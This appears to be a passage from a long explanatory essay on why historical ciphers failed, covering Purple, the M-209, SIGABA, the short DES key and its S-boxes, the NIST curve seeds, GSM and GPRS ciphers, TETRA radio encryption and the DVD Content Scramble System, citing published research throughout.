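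This split showed up in simple letter counts. If the six letters made up 40 percent of the Japanese text, each would average nearly 7 percent of the ciphertext, and each of the other twenty only 3 percent. Once the codebreakers picked out the six, they could write the message in rows of 25, so that every letter in a column had gone through the same scrambling. An older Japanese machine, Red, had also split the alphabet, and the Americans had already broken it. Japan used both machines for a while, which helped the Americans compare messages.

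Once the US Army's codebreakers, led by Frank Rowlett, had solved the six letters, they had partial texts and could guess the missing words. They also had the full text of some diplomatic notes Japan had delivered to the State Department. In September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan, a mathematician on the team, spotted the repeating patterns that revealed how Purple enciphered the other twenty letters. Leo Rosen then built a working copy from ordinary telephone switches. It produced the same results as the Japanese machine, though it used four switches in place of three larger ones.

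In April 1941 a German diplomat in Washington reported that the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic cipher, and German officials told Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. He informed Tokyo in Purple, the same cipher, so the Americans read the warning. Tokyo asked its Washington embassy about the report, and the embassy replied that its staff handled the codes carefully. The ambassador in Washington later reported that the Americans were reading some Japanese codes, but he didn't know which.

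Japan kept using its Purple cipher machine despite a warning about its security. The warning didn't explain how anyone could have broken Purple, and the embassy also used weaker codes that could account for a leak. Replacing Purple would have meant delivering new machines to embassies around the world. The German navy had treated warnings about Enigma in much the same way. The Allies went on reading Oshima's reports from Berlin, including his description of the German defenses on the French coast.

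### The M-209

The M-209 was a mechanical device the size of a lunchbox, designed by the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin. It had six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 pins, and the operator could set each pin to active or inactive. A drum behind the wheels held 27 sliding bars, each with two movable lugs. The drum turned once for every letter, and a bar slid sideways if one of its lugs met a wheel whose current pin was active. The number of bars that slid was the key number for that letter.

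Counting A as 0, the machine subtracted each plaintext letter from one less than the key number, wrapping around to Z if the result was negative. If the active pin on one wheel moved 3 bars and the active pin on another moved 7 different bars, the key number was 10, so E (4) became F (9 − 4 = 5). The same setting turned F back into E, so it also decrypted the message. The wheels returned to their starting position only after 101,405,850 letters.

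But two messages with the same pins, lugs and starting position had the same key numbers, so they were as vulnerable as any pair with a reused keystream. The Army Security Agency's *Report on the Solution of Messages in Depth* (1948), a translation of a German army codebreaker's account, describes how his section exploited this. If the two ciphertexts had U and D at the same place, for example, and the first plaintext had Z there, the second had to have Q. American operators typed Z between words, so the Germans tried likely words such as THREE, with a Z on each side, in one message and checked whether this produced English in the other.

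The Germans could also line up some messages that began at different positions. An operator chose a letter and six wheel positions and sent these unenciphered. He then enciphered the letter twelve times from those positions, and the first six usable results gave the real starting position. If one operator chose A and another chose B with the same six positions, each of the second operator's results was one letter earlier in the alphabet. His wheels therefore usually started one step behind the first operator's, and the Germans only had to drop the first letter of his message to line up the two.

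The Americans first used the M-209 in North Africa in December 1942, and the Germans broke into its traffic using two messages from January 1943, each 682 letters long. The pin and lug settings changed daily, but the Germans could read the traffic promptly whenever operators repeated a starting position.

From early 1943 the US Army assumed that German codebreakers could solve M-209 messages within hours, but it needed a machine that soldiers could carry and use without electricity. An order to move a battalion that afternoon has little value to an enemy who reads it the next morning. But messages with little value individually could be useful together. According to the German account, practice messages from troops waiting in England had helped the Germans build a fairly clear picture of the invasion army by the time it landed.

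In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Hagelin's company, Crypto AG. For decades the company sold many governments machines with weaknesses that the agencies could exploit.

### SIGABA

American codebreakers had attacked rotor machines before they designed SIGABA. In the 1920s William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist, solved messages from a rotor machine invented by Edward Hebern. He saw that the rotors' regular stepping was a weakness. If only one rotor moves for 25 letters in a row, the others act as a single fixed substitution, and the attacker can study the moving rotor separately.

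SIGABA therefore had five rotors to encipher the message and ten more to control which of those five moved. Each key press sent current through four contacts into five control rotors, some of which also moved during the message. The current took scrambled paths through these rotors and then through five small index rotors, which stayed still. It came out on one to four of five wires, and each live wire moved one of the enciphering rotors. Rowlett had the idea of using some rotors to control others. SIGABA had no reflector, so a letter could encipher to itself and the method of placing a crib in an Enigma message didn't work.

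The lack of a published wartime break of SIGABA would be weak evidence by itself, but the Allies captured German codebreakers and their files after the war. They even recovered the M-209 account, which someone had buried in a camp in Austria. A German success against SIGABA would probably have come to light too.

### Comparing the causes

| Machine | Entered service | First enemy success |
|---|---|---|
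| Lorenz | June 1941 | Messages of August 1941; current traffic from July 1942 |
| Purple | February 1939 | September 1940 |
| M-209 | December 1942 | Messages of January 1943 |
| SIGABA | About 1941 | None known |

Codebreakers first got into the Lorenz and the M-209 through operator errors, but the machines' designs made those errors damaging. Both machines added a keystream to the message, which Tutte considered a weakness however subtle the machine. He suspected that the Lorenz had a switch for returning the wheels to their starting position, in which case tired operators were bound to reuse a starting position occasionally. The Americans didn't need such a mistake to break Purple. Its fixed division of the alphabet let them solve six letters first, just as the Lorenz let the British test two wheels at a time.

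Codebreaking experience helped SIGABA's designers, but Germany had capable codebreakers too. Some of them told TICOM interrogators that they had improved another teleprinter machine, the Siemens T52, because they knew its early models could be broken. SIGABA also faced a weaker opponent, since Germany never built anything like the codebreaking operation at Bletchley Park. SIGABA was too heavy, expensive and delicate for front-line troops, so they carried the M-209.

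Even experienced designers made mistakes. Friedman and Rowlett hurriedly designed SIGCUM, an American teleprinter cipher machine that entered service in January 1943 before anyone had analyzed it thoroughly. Rowlett soon found that it was insecure, and the army withdrew it immediately. A redesigned version was in service by April and stayed in use until the 1960s.

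## Was the 56-bit key of DES too short, and how could anyone tell?

The armies that used the wartime machines kept their designs secret, but the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) published the full specification of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher meant for businesses. It appeared in March 1975 in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with a request for comments. Critics said the 56-bit key was too short, and they suspected that the cipher's unexplained tables hid a back door, a deliberate weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages.

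### How IBM's cipher became a standard

The design of DES began in the early 1970s, when a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. A thief who tapped the line could have recorded a message authorizing a payout and resent it until the machine was empty. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the IBM team, describes the request. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM submitted its cipher after a second public call in August 1974, and the National Bureau of Standards held two workshops in 1976 before issuing the standard in 1977. Banks adopted it for electronic transfers. The mathematician Susan Landau also lists its use in civilian satellite links and the use of a variant to protect UNIX passwords.

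The National Security Agency (NSA) advised IBM on the design. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Data Encryption Standard*, reports that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. A machine testing 10^12 keys a second could try every 48-bit key in under five minutes, every 56-bit key in 20 hours, and every 64-bit key in seven months.

### The price of a search machine

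That speed comes from a machine that two Stanford researchers, Diffie and Hellman (1977), proposed in *Special Feature Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*. It would have a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. The attacker needs one block of known plaintext and its ciphertext. Each chip encrypts the plaintext under its own share of the keys and stops if the result matches the ciphertext. The search would take 20 hours at most and 10 on average. Diffie and Hellman put the cost at about $20 million, so a machine that ran for five years would find more than 4,000 keys at under $5,000 each. Only a government or a very large company could have afforded it, but DES was supposed to protect banks from such opponents as well as from thieves.

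NBS had already considered the question in 1976, when it held a workshop where the assigned problem was to design a machine to recover DES keys. Speakers expected the number of logic gates on a chip to rise from about 3,000 in 1975 to 250,000 in 1981. If they were right, a search machine would soon need far fewer chips, so even if one was too expensive in 1976, it would not remain so.

Another official answer was that users could encrypt twice. The 1977 NBS workshop report includes an assurance that two DES chips in series would satisfy all the security requirements for the data in question. The two keys total 112 bits but don't give 112 bits of security, because an attacker with a known plaintext can encrypt it under all 2^56 possible first keys, store the results, and then decrypt the ciphertext under each possible second key until a result matches a stored one. This takes about 2^57 operations,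 only twice the work of breaking single DES. It also needs hundreds of millions of gigabytes of storage, so the advice was better than the operation count suggests.

Diffie and Hellman were probably too optimistic about the price. In the 1980s the Belgian engineer Frank Hoornaert proposed a more realistic machine that would cost $1 million and take up to four weeks to find a key. Matching the speed of the 1977 design would have taken about 34 of these machines, at $34 million. But the critics had also predicted that the price would fall rapidly, and it did. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, published a detailed design for a machine that would cost $1.5 million, including development, and find a key in three and a half hours on average. Each chip would work like an assembly line, holding 16 keys at once, one at each of the cipher's 16 rounds, and finishing the test of one key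 at every tick of its clock.

### The public searches

These machines existed only on paper, so officials could still dispute the estimates. RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption software, offered prizes for decrypting a DES message. In June 1997 DESCHALL, a group of volunteers who ran a search program in their computers' idle time, found the first key after about three months. Early in 1998 a second internet search took 40 days. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*, this search used 50,000 processors and tried about 85 percent of the keys, which works out to some 18 billion keys a second.

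The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, wanted to show that an attacker didn't need tens of thousands of volunteers. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), US officials had been claiming that industry and foreign governments could not decrypt DES, or would need months and multimillion-dollar networks of computers to decrypt one message. EFF built a machine in less than a year for under $250,000. In July 1998 the machine revealed the hidden message in another of the company's challenges, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys," after finding the key in 56 hours.

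The machine was an ordinary PC connected to boards of custom chips. According to O'Reilly, which published a book about it, each chip held 24 search units, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. Rambus' *DES Key Search* counts more than 37,000 active units, which gives about 92 billion keys a second. A unit decrypted a little ciphertext with each key and passed the key to the PC for stricter tests if the result looked plausible. If a quarter of all byte values can occur in ordinary text, for example, a wrong key produces eight plausible bytes with probability (1/4)^8, or one in 65,536, so the PC has to check only a small fraction of the keys.

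The machine was somewhat lucky to finish in 56 hours, because at the 88 billion keys a second that EFF announced, it would have searched only about a quarter of the 2^56 keys in that time. An average search covers half of the keys, or about 3.6 × 10^16, which takes about 4.6 days at 90 billion keys a second. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives an average of 4.5 days. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

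| Machine | Cost | Average time per key | Cost of testing 10^12 keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 (design) | $20 million | 10 hours | $20 million |
| Hoornaert, 1980s (design) | $1 million | 2 weeks | $34 million |
| Wiener, 1993 (design) | $1.5 million | 3.5 hours | $0.5 million |
| EFF, 1998 (built) | Under $250,000 | 4.6 days | $2.8 million |

The last column is calculated from the others and ignores inflation. EFF paid more per unit of speed than Wiener had estimated, partly because it spread its development costs over a much smaller machine. Even so, its price per unit of speed was about a seventh of Diffie and Hellman's.

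When DES became breakable in practice depends on the attacker. A civil liberties group could afford a key-search machine in 1998, while a rich government could probably have built one in secret by the 1980s. Searching for the key required no new mathematics. Diffie and Hellman had described the attack in the year the standard came out, estimated its price, and correctly predicted that the price would fall. Diffie (1998) expected people to keep using DES anyway, because they had spent so much on equipment for it.

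### The unexplained S-boxes

The second suspicion was about eight tables called S-boxes. DES splits a 64-bit block into two halves. In each round it mixes one half with 48 bits of the key, feeds the result through the S-boxes, XORs their output into the other half, and swaps the halves. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that an attacker can't describe with XOR alone. Without them, every ciphertext bit would be an XOR of certain message and key bits, and anyone with a few known plaintexts could find the key by solving simultaneous equations.

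A designer who wanted to hide a weakness would therefore have put it there. At the 1976 workshops, participants asked whether the entries were random. According to the NBS report, the designer admitted they were not and said that security required non-random entries. He added that IBM had agreed not to publish the design criteria because they coincided with some that were classified. Some participants questioned whether a public standard should rest on secret criteria.

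The first strong evidence about the tables came from outsiders. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described an attack that follows the difference between two messages instead of the messages themselves. Suppose the bits entering part of a round are 0110 in one message and 1100 in the other, and the key bits are 1011. XORing each with the key gives 1101 and 0111. The difference, found by XORing the pair, is 1010 both before and after this step, so the attacker knows it without knowing the key.

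The S-boxes then change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. There are 32 pairs of six-bit inputs that differ by 110100. If an S-box produced all 16 output differences equally often, each would occur for two of these pairs. Coppersmith notes that in one of the S-boxes, the output difference 0010 occurs for eight. An attacker can therefore predict it with probability 1/4, use it to predict a difference in the next round, and so on. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages with a chosen starting difference and looks for pairs whose ciphertexts differ in the predicted way.

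Such a pair narrows down the key. The attacker can use the ciphertext to find the message bits that entered the last round, and the prediction to find the difference that came out of each S-box. In the example, the eight pairs contain 16 inputs, so only 16 of the 64 possible values for six key bits are consistent with the result. A second pair usually leaves a different set of 16 that also includes the true value, so a few more pairs soon eliminate the others.

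Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by brute force. Their first attack failed against the full 16 rounds, and although they later found one that worked in theory, it needed about 2^47 chosen plaintexts.

In 1994 Coppersmith explained why differential cryptanalysis had done so badly against DES. IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974 and called it the T attack. They designed each S-box so that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight produce the same output difference. Each S-box that a difference passes through therefore multiplies the chance of a correct prediction by at most 1/4. They also arranged the wiring between rounds so that a difference would pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. Over the 12 rounds that matter, a difference passes through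 at least 19 S-boxes, so the probability is at most 1/4^19, or about one in 275 billion. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

Coppersmith was defending his own work, and he acknowledged that he had strong opinions about it. But readers can verify his main point by checking the criteria against the published tables, and other researchers had already worked out several of the criteria that way. The S-boxes also resist the attack much better than random ones would. This doesn't prove that they contain no other trap, though nobody has found one since 1975.

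### A similar mystery about elliptic curves

The NSA later supplied other unexplained numbers. Many websites sign their messages using points on an elliptic curve instead of RSA's large numbers, and they share a few standard curves. NIST published five of these in 2000, including the widely used P-256. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, explains that each curve came with an arbitrary seed, and that hashing the seed gives some of the curve's constants. This prevents a designer from picking a weak curve and working back to its seed. But if the NSA secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried seeds until it found such a curve. According to one story, the NSA's Jerry Solinas made the seeds by hashing a joke, but he died in 2023 without leaving a record of the phrase.

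On 16 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that an internal version of its model Claude had found the source of the seeds in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model compared the seeds with the output of random number generators common in the 1990s. Some seeds had zeros at regular places, which pointed to lrand48, a standard function in the C programming language. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backward to its starting value. For ten seeds, the starting values matched clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed the result.

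The match is convincing because each recovered state reproduces all 160 bits of its seed. It also makes a trap much less likely, since a designer choosing among the period's 30 million or so seconds has less freedom than one choosing an arbitrary 160-bit number. Someone could still have tried many starting times or skipped curves that didn't suit them. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* says the NSA's program used the first valid curve it found, but ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* says it passed over some valid ones for unknown reasons. Anthropic considers malicious selection implausible. One other seed and several of the curves' starting points remain unexplained, so TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* goes too far in reporting that the model found there were no weaknesses.

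People had good reason to be suspicious, because constants the NSA supplied for another standard, the random number generator DUAL_EC, contained a back door (Physics World, *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*). IBM at least had a reason for its silence about the S-boxes. If Anthropic is right, a sentence about the clock and the generator would have answered most of the questions about the curves in 2000.

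### The cheapest way to break DES

DES had mathematical weaknesses. The best known attack on them is linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. It uses XORs of message, ciphertext and key bits that equal 0 slightly more or less than half the time, and detects this bias with a large number of known plaintexts. IBM's criteria had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to an XOR of input bits, but Matsui used combinations of several output bits, which that rule didn't cover. In 1994 he recovered a key in 50 days on twelve workstations, using 2^43 known plaintexts that he generated himself.

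A real attacker would have to get those plaintexts from the victim, all encrypted under the same key. On a line carrying ten million bits a second, 2^43 blocks would take nearly two years to send, and the 2^47 chosen blocks for differential cryptanalysis about 30 years. Victims could stop Matsui's attack by changing their keys every day. The differential attack still works when the messages are encrypted under many different keys, but the attacker would have to get the victims to encrypt all that chosen text. EFF's machine needed only a few blocks, and the attacker could run it at home long after the victim had discarded the key.

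The mathematics of DES was therefore stronger than its key length. IBM's team had designed the cipher to resist an attack that outsiders took another 16 years to publish, but no choice of S-boxes could stop a $250,000 machine from finding the key in less than a week.

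## Why did the secret ciphers of mobile and radio networks fail?

Critics could estimate the cost of breaking DES because its specification was public. The designers of GSM, the European digital phone system that spread around the world, kept their ciphers secret, as did those of later systems for mobile data and police radio. Outsiders eventually obtained the designs and found that the ciphers were much weaker than their key lengths suggested. Some weaknesses were mistakes, and others were deliberate.

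### A5/1

GSM networks opened in the early 1990s. In *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (2008), Barkan, Biham and Keller explain that the politics of the 1980s kept strong cryptography from civilians, so the designers aimed only to make mobile calls as secure as landline calls. The designers encrypted the radio link and left the rest of the network unprotected.

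The original GSM cipher, A5/1, is a stream cipher with a 64-bit key. It has three shift registers of 19, 22 and 23 bits, and after each step the XOR of their end bits is the next keystream bit. If all three registers moved at every step, each keystream bit would be an XOR of key bits and bits of a public frame number, and an attacker with some known plaintext could solve for the key. The designers prevented this with a majority rule. One bit near the middle of each register is its marker, and a register moves only if its marker agrees with at least one of the other two. If the markers are 1, 0 and 1, the first and third registers move and the second stays still.

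A phone sends a frame of speech every 4.6 milliseconds. For each frame it loads the key and the frame number into the registers, runs them for 100 steps to mix the contents, and then produces 228 bits of keystream, half for each direction.

*Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) credits the researcher Marc Briceno with discovering that ten of the key's 64 bits were zero in every deployed version of A5/1. That left 2^54 possible keys, a quarter as many as DES has. A machine that tested them as fast as EFF's machine tested DES keys would have needed 2.3 days to try them all, compared with six and a half years for 2^64 keys.

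The approximate design of A5/1, a cipher used to encrypt GSM phone calls, leaked in 1994. Ross Anderson and Michael Roe soon proposed guessing the 41 bits in the two shorter registers and working out the third from the keystream. Their attack took about 2^45 steps, or more than a month on a PC from 2000. In 1999 Briceno extracted the exact design from a phone, and the GSM organization later confirmed it. By December, Biryukov and Shamir had drafted a much faster attack.

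### Turning a search into a lookup

The registers' contents, or state, determine all the keystream that follows, and 64 bits of keystream are usually enough to identify the state. An attacker could in principle compute the output of every state in advance, sort the results, and look up a call's keystream, but a table of all 2^64 states would take up about 300 billion gigabytes.

A partial table can work because the attacker needs only one match. Two minutes of keystream contain about four million (2^22) overlapping 64-bit strings, each produced by a different state. If the table holds *a* of the 2^64 possible states and the cipher passes through *b* states during the call, the expected number of matches is *ab*/2^64. Biryukov and colleagues estimated that a PC's disks could hold 2^35 states, which makes *ab* 2^57, about a hundred times too small to expect a match.

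They made a match much more likely by exploiting the majority rule. Under this rule, some states can be reached from up to four others and some from none, so some turn up more often, and these were the ones they stored. From a match, the attacker can run the registers backward to the start of the frame, remove the effect of the frame number and recover the key.

Disk lookups were also slow, so the researchers stored only states whose output began with a fixed 16-bit pattern, and searched the disk only when that pattern appeared in the keystream. This reduced four million lookups to about 64. With most ciphers, finding each such state would take about 65,000 attempts. But in A5/1, the bits that control movement and the bits that become output stay separate for about 16 steps, so the researchers could directly set the bits that produce the pattern.

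A second attack saved space by linking states into chains and storing only the two ends of each chain, an idea Martin Hellman published in 1980. Suppose that in a toy cipher state 17 gives the output 42, state 42 gives 08, state 08 gives 93, and state 93 gives 61. The attacker stores only 17 and 61 in a table. Later the attacker observes the output 08 and looks for the state that produced it. The attacker treats 08 as a state and computes 93 and then 61, which is in the table as the end of the chain that starts at 17. Computing forward from 17 gives 42 and then 08, so the state was 42. Longer chains save more storage but require more computation for each lookup.

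| Attack | Preparation | Keystream needed | 73 GB disks | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common states | 2^42 steps | 2 minutes | 4 | 1 second |
| Common states | 2^48 steps | 2 minutes | 2 | 1 second |
| Chains | 2^48 steps | 2 seconds | 4 | Minutes |

The attacker has to do the preparation only once, and then breaking each call takes little computation. Biryukov and colleagues tested samples of the preparation without completing it. They also assumed that the attacker already had the keystream, and made no claim about real GSM networks. The remaining obstacles were mostly money and effort. *A Real-World Attack Breaking A5/1 within Hours* (Gendrullis, Novotny and Rupp, 2008) used special-purpose hardware to recover a state from just 64 bits of keystream in about seven hours on average.

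### A5/2 and the shared key

Export restrictions applied to A5/1, so GSM's designers made a weaker cipher, A5/2, for other markets. By 2000, A5/2 served about 100 million customers, compared with 130 million for A5/1. A5/2 has a fourth register of 17 bits that controls the movement of the other three. One of its bits is always 1 after loading, so it has only 2^16 possible starting values. An attacker can try each value, work out how the other registers moved, and solve equations for their contents. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner announced an attack of about 2^16 steps in 1999, the year Briceno published the design.

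Their attack needed known plaintext, but one that Barkan and colleagues first presented in 2003 did not. Before encrypting a message, GSM phones add extra bits so that the receiver can correct radio errors. Suppose the message is 101 and the phone adds a 0, so that the XOR of all four bits is 0. The keystream 0111 turns 1010 into 1101. Because the four unencrypted bits XOR to 0, the XOR of the ciphertext bits, which is 1, is also the XOR of the keystream bits. An eavesdropper therefore learns a fact about the keystream without knowing the message. With enough of these facts, a PC could find an A5/2 key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call.

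This also endangered customers whose networks used A5/1. To create a key, a GSM network sends the phone a random number, which the phone's SIM card combines with a secret it shares with the network. The key is the same whichever cipher the phone then uses. The network picks the cipher, and the phone cannot check that the network is real.

An attacker can therefore record an A5/1 call, including the random number, which the network sends unencrypted. Perhaps years later, the attacker sets up a fake base station near the phone, sends the same number, and tells the phone to use A5/2. The phone recreates the old key and encrypts its acknowledgment with it. The attacker breaks A5/2, gets the key, and decrypts the recorded call. In a live version of this downgrade attack, the attacker sits between the phone and the network, which adds less than a second to an exchange for which the GSM standard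 allows 12 seconds.

The same attack worked against A5/3, a newer cipher with a published design, so replacing A5/1 with a better cipher didn't protect a customer whose phone still supported A5/2.

### GEA-1

GPRS, which added mobile data to GSM, had its own secret ciphers, GEA-1 and GEA-2. Barkan and colleagues mentioned a rumor that both were weak, but the first public analysis came only in 2021. Amzaleg and Dinur summarize the result in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*. GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, but because of how the cipher loads it, an attacker with 65 bits of keystream and 44 gigabytes of memory can recover the key in about 2^40 steps, which takes 18 minutes at a billion steps a second.

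The researchers tested whether GEA-1's weakness could be an accident by generating similar ciphers at random. According to Slashdot, they reported that a million attempts produced none nearly as weak. If random choices produced such a weakness once in 100,000 attempts, they should have seen about ten. This is strong evidence that the weakness was deliberate, although it can't show who ordered it. The researchers attributed the 40-bit security level to export regulations.

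They found no such trick in GEA-2. Their attack on it took about 2^45 steps and needed 12,800 bits of keystream, an amount that is hard to obtain. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had nevertheless decided that phones should stop supporting GEA-2.

### TEA1

ETSI also created TETRA, a radio standard for police, emergency services, armies and utilities. It is used in more than 100 countries, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). Its four original ciphers date from the mid-1990s, and manufacturers had to sign nondisclosure agreements to see them. TEA1 was for general use worldwide, TEA2 for European emergency services, and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA4 was also for general use, but hardly anyone adopted it.

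*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how the researchers extracted the first three ciphers from Motorola equipment. They used a software flaw to run their own code on a radio, but the ciphers were in an AES-encrypted module that the radio decrypted in a protected area. They recovered the AES key by repeatedly clearing part of an AES lookup table from the processor's fast memory and measuring how much longer decryption took.

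TEA1 officially has an 80-bit key. Crypto Museum, a website about cipher equipment, reproduces the code that loads it. The ten bytes of the key enter a four-byte register one at a time, and a lookup table mixes each with bytes already there. All ten affect the result, but the register can hold only 2^32 different values. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker can try all of those values in about four seconds, while trying every 80-bit key would take millions of years.

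Tweakers' *Onderzoekers vinden kwetsbaarheden in radio-encryptiestandaard van C2000* reports that the researchers broke TEA1 in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Its claim that 32 bits were still enough for good encryption in 1995 is wrong. One chip in Diffie and Hellman's 1977 design, testing a million keys a second, would have searched all 2^32 keys in 72 minutes.

Meijer and colleagues called the weakening deliberate. ETSI denied that it was a backdoor. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, ETSI said that it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies and in line with export controls. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* includes ETSI's explanation that these controls "determine the strength of the encryption." ETSI thus conceded the main point, that somebody chose the strength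 to satisfy a regulation. Customers thought they were buying an 80-bit cipher, which matters more than whether the weakening is called a backdoor.

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out that pipelines, railways and power companies used the TEA1 cipher and could not switch to TEA2. ETSI's Brian Murgatroyd replied that TEA3 was available to approved states, and that export rules constrained all three ciphers.

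### TETRA's clock and its second layer of encryption

Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2 or TEA3 themselves, but an attacker could make any TETRA cipher repeat its keystream. TETRA uses the network's time as its nonce, and a radio accepts the time from a base station without checking who sent it. An attacker can record an encrypted message, pose as a base station, and set the radio's clock back to just before that message. The radio then encrypts something new with the old keystream. If the attacker can guess the new text, they can recover the keystream and read the recorded message.

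Decrypting messages sent to the radio takes more work. The attacker sends the radio a forged message that depends on a guess at one keystream bit. The radio acknowledges the message only if its checksum is correct, so whether it replies reveals the bit. A padding oracle leaks information in a similar way.

ETSI pointed to software patches and new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, to fix the flaws that were not in TEA1. It also published the old ciphers, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. For TEA1 it recommended end-to-end encryption, an optional extra layer that only the recipient can decrypt.

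In August 2025 the same researchers reported flaws in that layer too. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that at least one ETSI-endorsed version had a weakness similar to TEA1's and was just as open to eavesdropping. The Stack counts six new vulnerabilities, four of them critical, including one that lets an attacker replay encrypted speech or inject false speech without the key. CCC's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* describes these products as often expensive and meant for the most sensitive uses. Suppliers sell several incompatible versions, so a flaw in one doesn't prove the others share it. But a customer who followed ETSI's advice in 2023 could have paid for a second layer with the same kind of weakness as the first.

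### Mistakes and instructions

| Weakness | Deliberate? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten zero bits in A5/1 keys | Probably | Every deployed version had them |
| A5/1's small state and marker positions | Probably not | The attacks that exploit them came later |
| A5/2's weak design | Yes | GSM needed a cipher it could export |
| One key for all GSM ciphers | Probably not | It exposed A5/1 users too |
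| GEA-1's key loading | Almost certainly | A million random designs were stronger |
| TEA1's 32-bit register | Yes | The code, and ETSI's own explanation |
| TETRA's unverified clock | Probably not | It exposed European emergency services |

The ten zero bits are the hardest to judge. Someone must have chosen them, and their obvious effect was to make a brute-force search 1,024 times faster, but no document explains the choice.

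A5/1's designers had a partial excuse for its small state. Although Hellman's work was available to them, nobody published the version for stream ciphers until 1995. They had less excuse for the shared key, because deriving a different key for each cipher would have confined the damage from A5/2 to calls that used it, without making the export cipher any stronger.

Secrecy hid both kinds of weakness from customers, though perhaps not from intelligence agencies. Tweakers mentions leaked documents that reportedly show American and British agencies targeting TETRA equipment, but they don't establish that the agencies knew about the weakness in TEA1. For years, anyone could have found the clock problem in the public part of the TETRA standard without seeing a cipher. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy of the rest of the standard discouraged researchers from looking.

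## Why did the secret ciphers in DVDs, transit cards and car keys fail?

The makers of DVD players, transit cards and car keys also kept their ciphers secret, but anyone could buy a device that ran the cipher, take it apart and study it for as long as they liked.

### The Content Scramble System

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts films on DVD so that only licensed players can show them. Wikipedia's *Content Scramble System* dates it to around 1996. In October 1999 someone anonymously posted source code for the cipher, and Frank Stevenson analyzed it in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999).

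CSS uses several layers of keys. Each player contains a few player keys. Each disc has its own disc key and stores 409 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key in the system. A player uses one of its keys to decrypt the matching copy, then uses the disc key to decrypt a title key. It combines the title key with bytes from each 2,048-byte sector to decrypt the film. If a player key leaked, the industry could in principle leave the copy encrypted with that key off future discs.

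All these keys have 40 bits, a length chosen to satisfy US export rules. The cipher loads 16 bits of the key into a 17-bit shift register and the other 24 into a 25-bit register. It sets the extra bit in each register to 1 so that neither starts with all zeros. Each register produces one byte at a time, and the cipher adds the two bytes, carrying any overflow into the next sum.

Stevenson's simplest attack guesses the contents of the short register. If the first keystream byte is 200 and the short register would produce 150 under that guess, the long register must have produced 50. Three of these subtractions give 24 bits, enough to work out the long register's contents. The attacker then computes the next three keystream bytes and checks them against the known ones. The attack needs six known bytes of keystream and at most 2^16 (about 65,000) guesses, while brute force would need up to 2^40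 (about a trillion).

CSS adds a scrambling step when it encrypts keys, but someone who knows both a key and its encrypted form can undo that step with 256 guesses. Anyone with one player key could therefore decrypt a disc key, compare it with the other 408 encrypted copies, and work out the other player keys, which ruined the plan for dealing with leaks. Stevenson posted a program for this, *Working PlayerKey cracker* (1999), on 28 October, within days of the cipher's publication.

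Stevenson soon found an attack that needed no player key. Each disc also stores a check value that lets a player confirm it has decrypted the disc key correctly. He could recover the disc key from this value in about 2^25 steps, which took a 450 MHz PC less than 18 seconds. At that rate, trying all 2^40 keys would have taken about a week. Since a disc's key never changes, even a cipher with a full 40 bits of security would have given a film little protection.

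### Why a better cipher would not have saved DVDs

Most people first heard about the break through DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that the DVD industry's licensing body refused to license players for Linux, an operating system with public source code, so Linux users had to work out CSS themselves. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old, released DeCSS in late October 1999. He said most of the code came from anonymous contacts on the internet.

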